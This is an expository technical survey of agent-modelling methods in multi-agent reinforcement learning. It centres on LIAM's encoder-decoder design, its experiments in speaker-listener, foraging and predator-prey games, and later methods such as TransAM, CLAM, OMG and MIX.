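LIAM's decoder receives only the embedding. Describing a variant of LIAM, Papoudakis and colleagues explain that if the decoder also received the partner's previous observation, it could copy the controlled agent's colour from that observation, and the embedding would not need to contain the colour. The agent would then lack that information during play, when it has no access to the partner's observation.

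The loss weights every number in the observation equally. This works for short lists of positions and colours, but an image may have thousands of pixels that reveal nothing about the other player. The researchers warn that methods that reconstruct observations can therefore learn poor embeddings from images, and they tested LIAM only on short lists of numbers.

Predicting the partner's observation can also train the encoder to retain information about things other than the partner's behaviour. In level-based foraging, another of the test games, two agents collect food on a 20-by-20 grid. The controlled agent sees only four squares in each direction, but its partner sees the whole grid. To predict the partner's observation, the encoder has to retain information about food that the controlled agent passed earlier and can no longer see. Part of any benefit in this game may therefore come from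 a better memory of the map.

### Training the policy without changing the encoder

LIAM's policy learns by advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning method. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much return the agent can still expect. Both receive the controlled agent's observation and the embedding, and they train together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{A2C} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_t^2 - \hat{A}\log p_t - \beta H\Big], \qquad \delta_t = r_{t+1}^1 + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

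Here $V_t$ is the critic's estimate of the return at step $t$, and $p_t$ is the probability the policy assigned to the action the agent took. The first term trains the critic. Suppose the critic estimates a return of −10, but the agent then receives a reward of −1 and the critic estimates −8 from the new position. Ignoring the discount, these add up to −9, so the first estimate was too low by 1 and training should raise it. The second term trains the actor. The advantage $\hat{A}$ measures how much better an action turned out than the critic estimated. It is positive here, so the actor becomes more likely to choose the same action in similar situations. The last term, the entropy $H$ with a small weight $\beta$, rewards some randomness in the policy so that the agent keeps exploring.

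The method does not depend on A2C. *JaxAHT* includes a version of LIAM that uses PPO, the algorithm that trained MeLIBA's policy.

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. The actor and critic take the embedding $z_t$ as input, so the gradient of their loss would normally pass back through it and change the encoder too. Papoudakis and colleagues stop this gradient at the embedding, so only the prediction loss changes the encoder.

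Zintgraf and colleagues made the same choice in VariBAD for several reasons. They found that training the encoder on reward was usually unnecessary and that leaving it out made training considerably faster. They also didn't have to choose how to weight the two losses, and the gradients of the losses couldn't interfere with each other. Keeping the losses separate also allows different learning rates. In LIAM, the encoder and decoder were stable enough to train at a learning rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.0003 for the actor and critic.

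The disadvantage, as in MeLIBA, is that reward never adjusts the encoder, so the encoder cannot learn which predictions matter for reward. Reward still affects the encoder indirectly, because it trains the policy, and the agent's actions affect what it observes. In double speaker-listener, an agent can earn more if it finds out its colour sooner, so A2C can teach the policy to send messages that prompt a reaction revealing that colour.

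### Learning a colour from a partner's reactions

Papoudakis and colleagues followed one episode of double speaker-listener in which the controlled agent was red and its partner was blue. They kept the decoder running to see what the embedding contained about the controlled agent's colour.

At the start, the decoder gave all three colours a value of about 0.3, close to the best guess for an agent that knows nothing. During the episode, the controlled agent sent different messages and observed how its partner reacted. By step 7, the decoder gave blue the highest value, and the agent had started moving towards the blue landmark. After step 10, when the agent had seen reactions to several different messages, the decoder switched to red and the agent turned towards the correct landmark.

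The partner's reactions are useful because they can reveal which code it uses. For example, suppose there are only two possible partners. The first uses message 1 for red and message 2 for blue, the second does the opposite, and each interprets the messages it receives using its own code. If the partner sends message 1, the controlled agent could be either red or blue. To find out, the controlled agent can send message 1 back. If the partner then heads for the red landmark, it uses message 1 for red, so the controlled agent is red. If it heads for the blue landmark, the controlled agent is blue.

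This test may briefly send the partner to the wrong landmark, which lowers the reward for both agents, so the controlled agent is again giving up some reward for information. The encoder also needs the controlled agent's past actions for this kind of inference, because a change in the partner's direction is hard to interpret without the message that came before it.

A single episode can only illustrate how the method works, but the correction was typical in that the decoder identified the agent's colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps across the test episodes.

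### When the other player leaves no trace

LIAM can learn about another player only if that player's actions affect what the controlled agent observes. Papoudakis and colleagues list this as one of its two main limitations; the other concerns images. Without such an effect, the controlled agent's history looks the same whichever fixed policy its partner is using, and so does the embedding. In the matching game, the average loss for predicting the partner's action would stay at 0.69.

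The other players' data provide the correct answers for training the encoder, but these data cannot add evidence that is missing from the controlled agent's history.

The researchers describe the problem as modelling "non-reactive agents", but LIAM can work even when a player does not react to the controlled agent. An A-type in the matching game ignores everything the learner does, yet a learner that sees its moves can identify it within a few rounds. Indirect traces can also be enough, such as when the controlled agent in level-based foraging finds that food has disappeared from a square where it saw some earlier.

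If both agents see the same landmarks, the encoder can predict that part of the partner's observation from its own agent's observation, even without any trace of the partner's actions. But this doesn't help it distinguish one fixed policy from another.

In many games, an agent sees evidence of the other players' behaviour only some of the time. In the predator-prey game, the prey sees the predators only when they are within range, and LIAM predicted the other players' actions less accurately there and in foraging than in double speaker-listener. The agent also needs the evidence early enough to act on it. Episodes in predator-prey and foraging last at most 50 steps, and LIAM starts each one with an empty memory, so an agent that identifies the other players at step 45 has little time to use the information.

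### What LIAM needs in training and in play

| Information or component | In training | In play |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled agent's observations and past actions | yes | yes |
| Controlled agent's rewards | yes, for the actor and critic | no |
| Modelled agents' observations and actions | yes, as targets for the decoder | no |
| Which fixed policy the modelled agent is using | no | no |
| Decoder and critic | yes | no |

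LIAM does not need labels showing which policy its partner is using, even in training. This makes it easier to train with a varied group of players, because nobody has to sort them into types. But training does require the observations and actions of every modelled agent at every step, matched to the controlled agent's record of the same game. The decoder's output also grows in proportion to the number of other players, because it predicts what each of them observes and does.

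*TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) replaces LIAM's recurrent encoder with a transformer. Like LIAM's, its decoder predicts the other agents' observations and actions and is used only in training. But its encoder also takes in the controlled agent's previous reward, so the agent has to receive its rewards during play. That is easy in a game with a running score, though it may be impossible for a robot whose designers calculated the reward in a simulator from positions the robot cannot measure.

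### Centralised training with decentralised execution

LIAM uses centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). The training algorithm can use information from all the agents, but each agent chooses its actions during play using only its own history. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls the idea "quite vague" and knows of no formal definition. Amato counts as centralised any information or coordination available during learning but not during play.

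Amato traces the idea to studies of team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, in which researchers worked out a solution for a whole team and then gave each member its part. Others later used the same approach in planning for agents that each see only part of the state, and then in reinforcement learning.

CTDE methods usually train a whole team. Some learn a joint Q-function made up of one Q-function for each agent, and each agent then acts using only its own. Others use a centralised critic, which can use every agent's data to evaluate their actions. LIAM trains only one agent. The other players' data serve as prediction targets for the decoder, and the critic uses no information beyond what the policy has.

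In double speaker-listener, a centralised critic could use the controlled agent's colour to estimate accurately whether a move towards the red landmark was good. The policy would learn from these estimates, but during play it would have to infer its colour using whatever memory it had. LIAM's policy instead receives an embedding that a separate network has trained to contain the colour. Wallace and colleagues draw the same distinction, saying that a centralised critic passes on information about the other agents implicitly, while agent modelling learns it explicitly.

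Amato notes that CTDE fits cooperative tasks most naturally, and that its use in competitive tasks depends on what information is available. A team that trains together can share its data, but a real rival has no reason to reveal what it sees, so training LIAM against one requires a copy of the rival or a convincing substitute.

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) combines LIAM's approach with team training. Its system, POAM, controls several members of a team while the rest follow their own policies. Each controlled agent has an encoder that reads only that agent's history, and decoders that predict what all its teammates observe and do. As in LIAM, the system needs the teammates' data only during training. POAM also trains its critic on data from the uncontrolled teammates, because they are often more competent than the controlled agents at first. It doesn't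 train the policy on these data, because policy updates are very sensitive to actions from a different policy.

### Where the training data can come from

The simplest source of the other players' data is a simulator. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers typically assume one for centralised training. A simulator already calculates every player's observations to run the game, so recording them takes little extra work.

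The simulated players still need policies, and researchers usually build these themselves. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained teammates with five existing algorithms. They checked that teams from different training runs did not work well together, which is a sign that the teams had learned different conventions.

It's harder to get data on players that someone else has built. Wang and colleagues give the example of a warehouse where robots from two companies have to lift a box together. One company could record what the other's robots do, but it would probably need the other's logs to find out what their sensors detected. It might instead build imitations of those robots and train with them in a simulator, but the result would depend on how good the imitations were.

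LIAM's encoder and decoder can learn from recordings of past games if the recordings include both players' observations and actions. But the policy learns by trying out actions, and a recorded player cannot respond to an action that nobody took. This did not matter in DRON's quiz-bowl experiment, which treated each person's buzz time as fixed. It would matter in double speaker-listener, because the agent learns about its partner by sending messages and watching the response.

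One solution is to train an artificial player on the recordings. *JaxAHT* includes records of 1,299 foraging games played by 180 people and uses them to train a policy that plays well but in a human-like way. For the cooking game Overcooked, it trains policies to imitate existing recordings of people. *JaxAHT* uses these players to test agents, but LIAM could also train with players of this kind, because a simulator can provide everything they observe and do. However, LIAM might learn habits of the artificial players that real people don't share.

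*Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Chang and colleagues, 2024) argues that LIAM's requirements are often unrealistic, especially when an agent works with people, because observations from a person's point of view are difficult to obtain. A computer game can record which keys someone pressed and what was on the screen, but not what they noticed. Away from a screen, even these records may be unavailable. Training on the person's actions alone would be easier, but LIAM earned significantly less reward in double speaker-listener when Papoudakis and colleagues left out the observation target.

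If the other players' data are unavailable, an encoder can still learn from the controlled agent's own experience. VariBAD does this by predicting the agent's own observations and rewards. CLAM, proposed by Ma and colleagues, instead takes two sections from each recorded episode and blanks out some steps in one. The encoder learns to give sections from the same episode similar embeddings, and sections from different episodes different ones. Since the other player keeps the same policy throughout an episode, the embeddings should come to reflect that policy. Ma and colleagues report that CLAM improved performance by at least 28% on their cooperative and competitive tasks.

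CLAM's training signal is less direct than LIAM's. Two sections of one episode may share a map or a starting position, so the encoder could learn to match those instead of the other player's behaviour. If the modelled agent has ten equally likely policies, about a tenth of the pairs the encoder learns to separate come from games against the same policy.

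## What the tests of LIAM showed

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) tried LIAM's approach in a forerunner called LIOM, described in *Opponent Modelling with Local Information Variational Autoencoders*. They then tested LIAM in double speaker-listener (cooperative), predator-prey (competitive) and level-based foraging (a mix of both). The main results compare how six methods performed when paired with the ten fixed policies used in training.

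### The games and the players

In level-based foraging, two agents and four pieces of food start at random positions on a 20-by-20 grid, each with a random level. Agents can pick up a piece of food by standing next to it if their levels add up to at least the food's level. The reward for each piece is its level divided by the sum of all four food levels.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues use a smaller version of the game and divide the reward for a joint pickup in proportion to the agents' levels. Under that rule, a level-1 agent with a level-2 partner earns 1/8 for taking the level-1 piece alone and another 1/8 for helping with the level-3 piece. The agent gets the second reward only if its partner joins in, so it benefits from knowing where the partner is heading.

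In predator-prey, the controlled agent is the prey, which faces three predators and two large obstacles. It receives a reward of 1 when exactly one predator catches it and -1 when two or more do. The predators' rewards are the reverse. The prey therefore does best by staying close to one predator and away from the others. According to Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, the prey in the published code sees predators and obstacles only within a distance of 0.5 and is penalized for leaving the area.

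The researchers made the ten policies for each game in different ways:

- In double speaker-listener, they wrote ten codes for the colours by hand. They also trained five pairs of agents to navigate, using MADDPG, a method in which each agent's critic sees every agent's data. Each of the ten resulting navigators got one code.
- In foraging, four policies follow simple rules, such as going to the closest food or to the closest food that the agent's level allows. Three more come from MADDPG and three from independent A2C, in which each agent learns separately.
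- In predator-prey, each policy is a team of three predators, combined at random from four hand-written predators and six trained ones. One of the hand-written predators chases the prey, and another chases the nearest predator.

The researchers trained each method five times with different random seeds. After every 1,000 training episodes, they tested the agent for 100 episodes. They plotted the average with a band of two standard errors on each side, which they call a 95% confidence interval. With only five runs, this band covers the true average about 88% of the time, so small gaps between the curves should be read with some caution.

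### What each comparison isolates

All six methods use A2C, and they differ in what they learn about the other player and from which data.

| Method | What its memory or encoder learns from | Other player's data in training | Other player's data in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIAM | reconstructing the other player's observations and actions | yes | yes |
| LIAM | the same, but from the controlled agent's history | yes | no |
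| CARL | matching the two players' histories | yes | no |
| CBAM | identifying the fixed policy | policy label only | no |
| VariBAD | predicting the controlled agent's own observations and rewards | no | no |
| NAM | reward | no | no |

FIAM (Full Information Agent Model) is the upper reference. Its encoder receives the other player's actual observations and actions, so the gap between FIAM and LIAM measures how much performance LIAM loses by having to infer them.

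NAM (No Agent Model) is the lower reference. It is a recurrent policy much like RL², the baseline in the MeLIBA experiments, but it does not receive past rewards as input, and its memory starts empty in every episode. Papoudakis and colleagues made these changes so that all the local methods had the same information.

VariBAD works much like MeLIBA but predicts the controlled agent's own observations and rewards. The researchers removed reward from the encoder's input but still trained the model to predict it. Comparing VariBAD with LIAM shows whether an agent can learn enough by predicting its own experience.

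CBAM (Classification-Based Agent Modelling) uses a recurrent classifier to assign a probability to each of the ten policies. The agent's policy receives these probabilities along with the current observation. This tests whether it is enough for the agent to know which player it is facing.

CARL (Contrastive Agent Representation Learning) uses the same privileged data as LIAM but does not reconstruct them. One encoder reads the controlled agent's history and a second reads the other player's. Training makes their embeddings similar if they come from the same episode and different otherwise, by minimising

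$$-\sum_t \log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(z_t^{1,m}, z_t^{-1,m})/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(z_t^{1,m}, z_t^{-1,j})/\tau\right)}.$$

Here $z_t^{1,m}$ is the controlled agent's embedding in episode $m$, $z_t^{-1,j}$ is the other player's in episode $j$, and $\cos$ measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. If a batch holds ten episodes and all the embeddings are identical, the loss is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ per step. It falls as the correct match stands out from the other nine. The agent doesn't need the second encoder during play.

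### How close LIAM came to full information

In all three games, LIAM's returns were closer to FIAM's than to NAM's and higher than those of VariBAD, CARL and CBAM. Papoudakis and colleagues present these results as learning curves, in plots that run from about −25 to −7.5 in double speaker-listener, from 0 to 0.5 in foraging and from −10 to 20 in predator-prey.

In double speaker-listener, the reward at each step is minus the average distance between the agents and their landmarks. Over 25 steps, a lead of 2.5 points means the agents were on average 0.1 closer to their landmarks at each step. In foraging, both players together can earn at most 1, so a return of 0.5 is half of the total available. In predator-prey, a lead of one point equals one extra catch by a lone predator.

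CARL had the same training data as LIAM but earned lower returns, which shows that the data alone isn't enough. The researchers explain this with an example from foraging. If the controlled agent sees its partner on a certain square, that square also appears in the partner's observation. The encoders can match the two histories by the square alone, so training gives them little pressure to retain anything else. LIAM's decoder has to reconstruct the whole observation, so its encoder also needs to retain information about food.

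The researchers chose their settings in double speaker-listener and kept them for the other games, except for the weight on exploration in foraging. LIAM's returns stayed close to the best for most combinations of learning rates they tried, so its performance does not seem to depend on a lucky choice. They describe a search over learning rates for A2C and LIAM but no separate search for each baseline, which may have favoured LIAM. In a 2026 retest, *JaxAHT* found that LIAM did about as well as ordinary PPO in foraging.

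### Why a policy label helped in only one game

CBAM came close to LIAM in double speaker-listener and beat the other local baselines. The ten partners there use clearly different codes, so the classifier learned to identify them accurately. Once the agent knows which partner it has, it can interpret that partner's message and work out its own colour.

In the other two games, the classifier could not separate the policies. Two of the foraging rules, going to the closest food and going to the closest food of a suitable level, produce the same behaviour whenever the closest food is suitable. The controlled agent also sees at most 81 of the 400 squares, so it often cannot see its partner. In predator-prey, two teams may share a predator, because the researchers drew all the teams from the same ten predators.

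Even a correct label would leave out much of what matters in foraging, such as the partner's current position and which food remains, while LIAM's embedding can include this information.

Labels also became less useful when there were more of them. In the supplement, Papoudakis and colleagues combined each of the ten codes with each of the ten navigators to make 100 partners for double speaker-listener, and LIAM's lead over CBAM grew considerably. They argue that CBAM would need a very flexible policy to respond to 100 labels. Ten partners shared each code, so CBAM had to learn the same code separately for ten labels. LIAM can give those partners similar embeddings.

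### What the embeddings contained

The researchers mapped embeddings from step 20 of double speaker-listener using t-SNE, which plots long vectors as points in two dimensions and tries to keep similar vectors together. Episodes with the same partner formed clusters, but each partner appeared in more than one cluster. The researchers suspect that the clusters also reflect the controlled agent's colour and the partner's message. If so, the embedding describes the current episode as well as the partner's policy.

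The decoder's predictions support this. After ten steps, it identified both the controlled agent's colour and the partner's action more than 90% of the time. Random guessing would get the colour right a third of the time. A partner's message depends only on its code and the colour it sees, so it stays the same for the whole episode, which makes the action somewhat easier to predict. The colour result is stronger evidence because the controlled agent never observes its own colour.

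The LIAM experiments examined only LIAM's embedding, so they don't show whether NAM's memory held the same information. To answer that question for MeLIBA, Zintgraf and colleagues trained a classifier on the memory of RL².

### Six altered versions

Papoudakis and colleagues also changed parts of LIAM and retrained it in double speaker-listener. All six altered versions earned less than the original.

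| Version | What the encoder reads | What the decoder predicts |
|---|---|---|
| LIAM | own observations and actions | partner's observations and actions |
| No-Act-Recon | own observations and actions | partner's observations |
| No-Obs-Recon | own observations and actions | partner's actions |
| No-Act | own observations | partner's observations and actions |
| No-Obs | own actions | partner's observations and actions |
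| LIAM-Local | own observations and actions | own next observation and own action |
| LIAM-VAE | own observations and actions | partner's observations and actions |

LIAM-VAE outputs a distribution instead of a single vector and is penalized when the distribution moves away from what the previous steps predicted, much as MeLIBA is. The researchers think this penalty was too restrictive and made the embeddings less informative. They tried weakening or replacing it, but found no important benefit over the simpler LIAM.

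LIAM did significantly worse when its encoder did not receive the agent's own actions. By contrast, the returns of LIOM, which also used past rewards, had barely changed in double speaker-listener and foraging when the researchers removed either the previous action or the reward. Rewards may have partly made up for the missing actions, since they indicate whether the agents are getting closer to their landmarks.

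### What the lead over NAM can establish

LIAM's lead over NAM doesn't by itself show that an explicit model is better than ordinary memory, because any of three differences between LIAM and NAM could account for it. LIAM trains on the other player's observations and actions, which NAM never receives, and it has an extra prediction task and a separate encoder.

LIAM-Local keeps the separate encoder and a prediction task, but its targets come from the controlled agent's own experience. It had the lowest returns of all the altered versions. A prediction task is therefore not enough to produce LIAM's returns, and the other player's data contributed a lot. LIAM-Local was tested in only one game, but VariBAD's lower returns suggest the same for all three.

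LIAM-Local may still make local memory look worse than it is. LIAM's encoder is not trained on reward, and its policy has no other memory. If LIAM-Local works the same way, its encoder is trained only to retain what helps predict the agent's own experience. NAM's memory is trained on reward, so it can retain useful facts about the partner.

A more decisive test would give a recurrent policy the same privileged targets as LIAM and train its memory on both prediction error and reward. If that policy matched LIAM, the benefit would come from the data and the prediction task, and the separate model would be unnecessary. None of the five baselines or six altered versions includes this test.

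It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from modelling the partner's behaviour. In double speaker-listener, the most valuable hidden fact is the controlled agent's own colour, which appears in the partner's observation only because of the game's design. A simulator could supply that colour directly as a training target. But No-Act-Recon, which learned to predict the partner's observation but not its actions, did significantly worse than LIAM, so predicting actions also helped.

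### Partners the agent had not met

The supplement's test with 100 partners also used the same policies for training and testing, so neither that test nor the main results measure how LIAM performs against unseen policies. With five possible messages and a different one for each colour, there are 60 possible codes, and the researchers could have held some back for testing.

LIOM trained with eight policies in each game and was then tested against the remaining two, which it had not seen. The table compares its average returns over five seeds with those of TOM, which reads the other player's data during play, and NOM, which has no opponent model. In speaker-listener, a simpler game, one agent announces a colour and the controlled agent only listens and moves.

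| Method | Foraging | Speaker-listener | Double speaker-listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOM | 0.27 | −19.39 | −28.24 |
| LIOM | 0.35 | −6.94 | −20.82 |
| TOM | 0.31 | −6.15 | −15.93 |

LIOM beat NOM in every game. In double speaker-listener, they had earned similar returns with familiar partners, so LIOM's advantage appeared only with new ones. Papoudakis and colleagues conclude that NOM had merely memorised observations. But each game had only two unseen policies, so the result could depend heavily on which two were used.

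The speaker-listener result may not carry over to LIAM. LIOM could use its past rewards, and the researchers found these were its most important input in that game. A listener can walk towards a landmark and tell from the reward whether it is getting closer to the right one, even if it has never encountered the speaker's code. LIAM has no reward input, so it would have to decode a new partner's messages from what it observes.

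LIOM's foraging score is also higher than TOM's, although TOM has more information during play. In that version of foraging the controlled agent saw the whole grid, so the extra data added little. A method with full information may still learn a poorer policy, so its score is a useful reference but not a true upper limit.

### A transformer in place of the recurrent encoder

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested whether a more powerful encoder would improve on LIAM. An LSTM must retain information through every intervening step to use it later, whereas a transformer can directly access any step in a fixed window and give more weight to the most relevant ones. Their model, TransAM, turns each reward, action and observation into a separate vector, processes the sequence in four transformer layers, and passes the output for the latest observation to its policy. The decoder and the A2C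 training work as in LIAM.

The researchers tested it in four games, with five training runs of 10 million steps for each method. Predator-prey and foraging were much like LIAM's versions. Predator-prey had a penalty of 10 if the prey reached the boundary. In cooperative navigation, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. In Overcooked, two chefs shared a cramped kitchen and received a reward of 20 for each onion soup they served within 400 steps.

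TransAM matched or exceeded the returns of an oracle that received the other players' observations and actions during play. LIAM performed similarly, so the transformer improved returns modestly at most. TransAM's largest lead over the baselines was in Overcooked. In foraging, it had trouble predicting the other player and did not clearly beat the other methods. TransAM also uses past rewards as input, which LIAM as originally designed does not, so the comparison between them does not isolate the effect of the transformer.

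More accurate predictions did not reliably lead to higher returns. One baseline, PEL, adapts the method of Jing and colleagues to use only the controlled agent's history. It predicted actions at least as accurately as TransAM in three of the four games but earned the lowest returns in most of them. LIAM predicted actions less accurately than PEL but earned much higher returns. Wallace and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reconstructing the other players' policies and earning reward.

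Their tests of altered versions of TransAM in cooperative navigation show a similar pattern.

| Version of TransAM | Return | Accuracy in predicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −48.76 | 86% |
| Reward, action and observation merged into one vector | −48.94 | 79% |
| Policy receives an average over the whole window | −49.37 | 62% |
| Decoder predicts only actions | −49.93 | 72% |

Averaging over the window lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points but return by only about 1%. The version that predicted only actions was more accurate than the averaging version but had a lower return. Wallace and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, and the differences in return are small enough that the order could change with other random seeds. Their experiments also draw the other players from the set used in training, so the results don't show whether a transformer adapts better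 than LIAM to unseen policies.

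## MIX, which learns what to predict about the other player

Wallace and colleagues found that a model can predict another player's actions accurately without improving the agent's return much. To find out which predictions are worth training on, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compare four candidates: the other player's next action, its current observation, a future state of the game, and the controlled agent's own future reward. They argue that the best choice depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent only needs to know the opponent's next move, and predicting later states adds little because nothing carries over from one round to the next. In chess, the next move is useful too, but strong play depends on positions several moves ahead.

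Earlier systems fix in advance what to predict about the other player. MeLIBA predicts actions, LIAM predicts actions and observations, and OMG predicts future states. MIX (Mixer of Intention eXperts), proposed by Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, trains on four targets, including these, and uses reward to learn how much of each prediction to pass to the policy.

### The case for predicting a future state

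Yu, Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*, argue that predicting the next action is short-sighted. An opponent walking from square (0, 0) to square (2, 2) can take six different four-step routes, so its destination is easier to predict than its route. Different opponents may also pass through the same situations, so an agent that has learned to respond to those situations should cope better with an unseen opponent.

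During training, the system OMG picks one of the next few states in a recorded game as the opponent's "subgoal", and a network learns to infer this subgoal from the history up to that point. OMG makes the choice using the controlled agent's own value estimates. The optimistic version, meant for cooperative games, takes the state with the highest value, and the conservative version, meant for games with mixed interests, takes the lowest. Because the choice depends on the agent's estimates, the subgoal may not be a state the opponent was trying to reach.

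In a small foraging game, OMG scored about as well as LIAM but finished in fewer steps. In the combat game StarCraft, Yu and colleagues tested OMG with 30 unseen sets of teammates, and the optimistic version beat every baseline. OMG's performance depended on how many steps it looked ahead. Looking one step ahead is close to predicting the next action, while with ten steps OMG could skip important states and did worse.

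OMG assumes that the agent sees the other players' actions during play, and *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) points out that OMG also infers subgoals from the full state. MIX, like LIAM, uses the other players' data only in training.

### Four encoders and a gate

MIX has four recurrent encoders. Each reads the controlled agent's observation $o_t^1$ and previous action $a_{t-1}^1$, and each produces its own embedding: $z_t^a$ for actions, $z_t^o$ for observations, $z_t^s$ for future states and $z_t^r$ for future rewards. A separate decoder $h^k$ turns each embedding into a prediction. The first three pairs learn by minimising the squared error

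$$\mathcal{L}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h^k(z_t^k) - y_t^k \rVert^2\right], \qquad k \in \{a, o, s\},$$

where $y_t^k$ is the correct answer from the recorded game. For future states, that answer consists of both players' observations one or two steps later.

The fourth encoder learns to predict $R_t$, the sum of the controlled agent's rewards over the next $N$ steps. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues set $N$ between 2 and 10, depending on the game. They use a contrastive loss, much like CARL's, but it matches an embedding to a future reward and not to another player's history:

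$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp\left(h^r(z_t^r)\cdot l(R_t)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\left(h^r(z_t^r)\cdot l(R_j)/\tau\right)}\right].$$

The layer $l$ turns a reward total into a vector, the dot product scores how well that vector fits the embedding, and $j$ runs over all the moments in the training batch. Suppose a batch has ten moments, and the agent earns 1 after one of them and 0 after the other nine. If the embedding contains no information about the reward, the best possible loss is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. If the embedding is enough to identify the moment that precedes the reward, the loss for that moment approaches 0. The loss for each of the other nine approaches $\log 9 \approx 2.20$, because their totals are identical. The average is about 1.98, and the drop of 0.33 equals the uncertainty about the reward that the embedding has removed.

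A gate combines the four embeddings. MIX first converts each one into a vector $e_t^k$ of the same length and scale. The gate then computes weights for every element of these vectors:

$$z_t^{\text{MIX}} = \sum_k w_t^k \odot e_t^k.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, and for each element the four weights are positive and add up to 1. DRON's gate gives each expert a single weight. With two vectors $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, such a gate can only produce results in which one element is the negative of the other, such as $(0.8, -0.8)$. MIX can give the first vector a weight of 0.9 in the first element and 0.2 in the second to produce $(0.8, 0.6)$. The policy receives this mixture along with the current observation.

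Reward trains the gate, so it can change how much the policy relies on each prediction, but as in LIAM, it does not train the encoders. The encoders share no parameters, so improving one prediction cannot make another worse, and nobody has to choose how to weight the four losses.

### Less uncertainty about the return

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues justify the reward encoder with a short proof. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $G_t$ be the return from step $t$ onwards, and let $\rho_t$ stand for the list of the next $N$ rewards. The proof shows that

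$$\mathcal{H}(G_t \mid z_t^r, o_t^1) \le C + \mathcal{H}(\rho_t) - I(\rho_t; z_t^r).$$

The left side is the agent's remaining uncertainty about the return, given its observation and the embedding. The right side is an upper bound on that uncertainty, which falls as the embedding becomes more informative about the coming rewards. $C$ accounts for the rewards after those $N$ steps.

In the last round of the matching game, an agent that always plays A and doesn't know its partner's type is equally likely to get a reward of 0 or 1, which is one bit of uncertainty. An embedding that reveals the type reduces this to 0.72 bits, because the agent then expects a match with probability 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the type. No rewards follow, so $C$ is zero. The critic can estimate the return more accurately with such an embedding, which should make training more stable.

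But lower uncertainty about the return does not guarantee better actions. The rewards in the formula are those the agent earns with its current policy. If the agent in the matching game still chooses at random, as it might early in training, it matches half the time with either type of partner. Its future rewards contain no information about the partner's type, so the reward encoder is not trained to encode the type, even though the agent needs it to improve. The action encoder would encode it, because the two types play different actions.

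Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, prove a related result for single agents. In their example, an embedding predicts future states as well as possible without using the agent's action. It can treat two states as the same because they have the same possible outcomes, even though reaching the rewarding outcome takes a different action in each. The best policy based on this embedding gets half the achievable reward. Adding the action to the prediction solves the problem. Their objectives predict states rather than rewards, but MIX's reward encoder also predicts without the agent's next action.

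The bound has two other limits. $C$ may be large, since the encoder looks at most 10 steps ahead in episodes of up to 200. And the information doesn't have to concern the other player. For example, an embedding that records how close the agent is to some food also reduces uncertainty about the return.

### Tests in four games

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared MIX with LIAM, MeLIBA, OMG and plain PPO, which has neither a model nor a memory. All five train their policies with PPO.

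| Game | What the controlled agent sees | Modelled agents | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | part of the state | 6 seen and 6 unseen hand-written strategies | 10 |
| Predator-prey | part of the state | teams of three trained predators | 5 (seen), 10 (unseen) |
| Foraging | everything | one trained partner | 5 |
| Football | everything | six players run by the game's built-in AI | 20 (seen only) |

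In Kuhn poker, each episode consisted of 33 to 50 hands against one opponent. The agent saw the opponent's card after every hand, even if someone had folded, which made learning about the opponent much easier than in ordinary poker. One unseen strategy came from each of the six regions of the strategy space, so every possible best response was useful against one of them. MIX and LIAM did best against both seen and unseen opponents. The researchers had expected LIAM to do well because a hand lasts only two or three steps, so there is little to gain from predicting further ahead.

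For predator-prey and foraging, the researchers trained the other players one after another, using a bonus to reward each for acting differently from the average of those before it. They made three sets of players for each game: one with no bonus, one with a small bonus, and one with a bonus twice as large. More diverse players generally widened the gaps between the methods. This makes sense, because an agent loses little by failing to identify the other player if all the possible players call for much the same response.

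Against seen players, MIX had the highest returns in all three versions of predator-prey and in the most diverse version of foraging. OMG matched it in the other two versions of foraging. Against unseen players, every method did worse and the results were noisier. MIX still did best in most cases, but OMG beat it in foraging without the diversity bonus. In predator-prey with the most diverse unseen predators, MIX was the only method whose performance did not collapse.

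OMG did poorly in predator-prey. With the least diverse predators, it earned less than plain PPO even against teams it had trained with. The researchers think this is because OMG has to infer the whole future state from only what the prey can see nearby. They had to restrict its input to the prey's own observations, so the result isn't evidence against OMG in the fully visible games it was designed for. LIAM also struggled in predator-prey and foraging. The foraging agent could see the whole grid in these tests, so LIAM could not gain anything from reconstructing what its partner saw, though it may have in the original tests.

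In football, the agent started with the ball and had to get past two defenders and a goalkeeper, with three more defenders chasing it. It could earn up to 2 points, one for scoring and one for moving the ball forward. MIX clearly beat the other four methods and learned faster. OMG was less competitive than in foraging, even though it could see everything, which suggests that its approach does not scale well to games with more complicated states.

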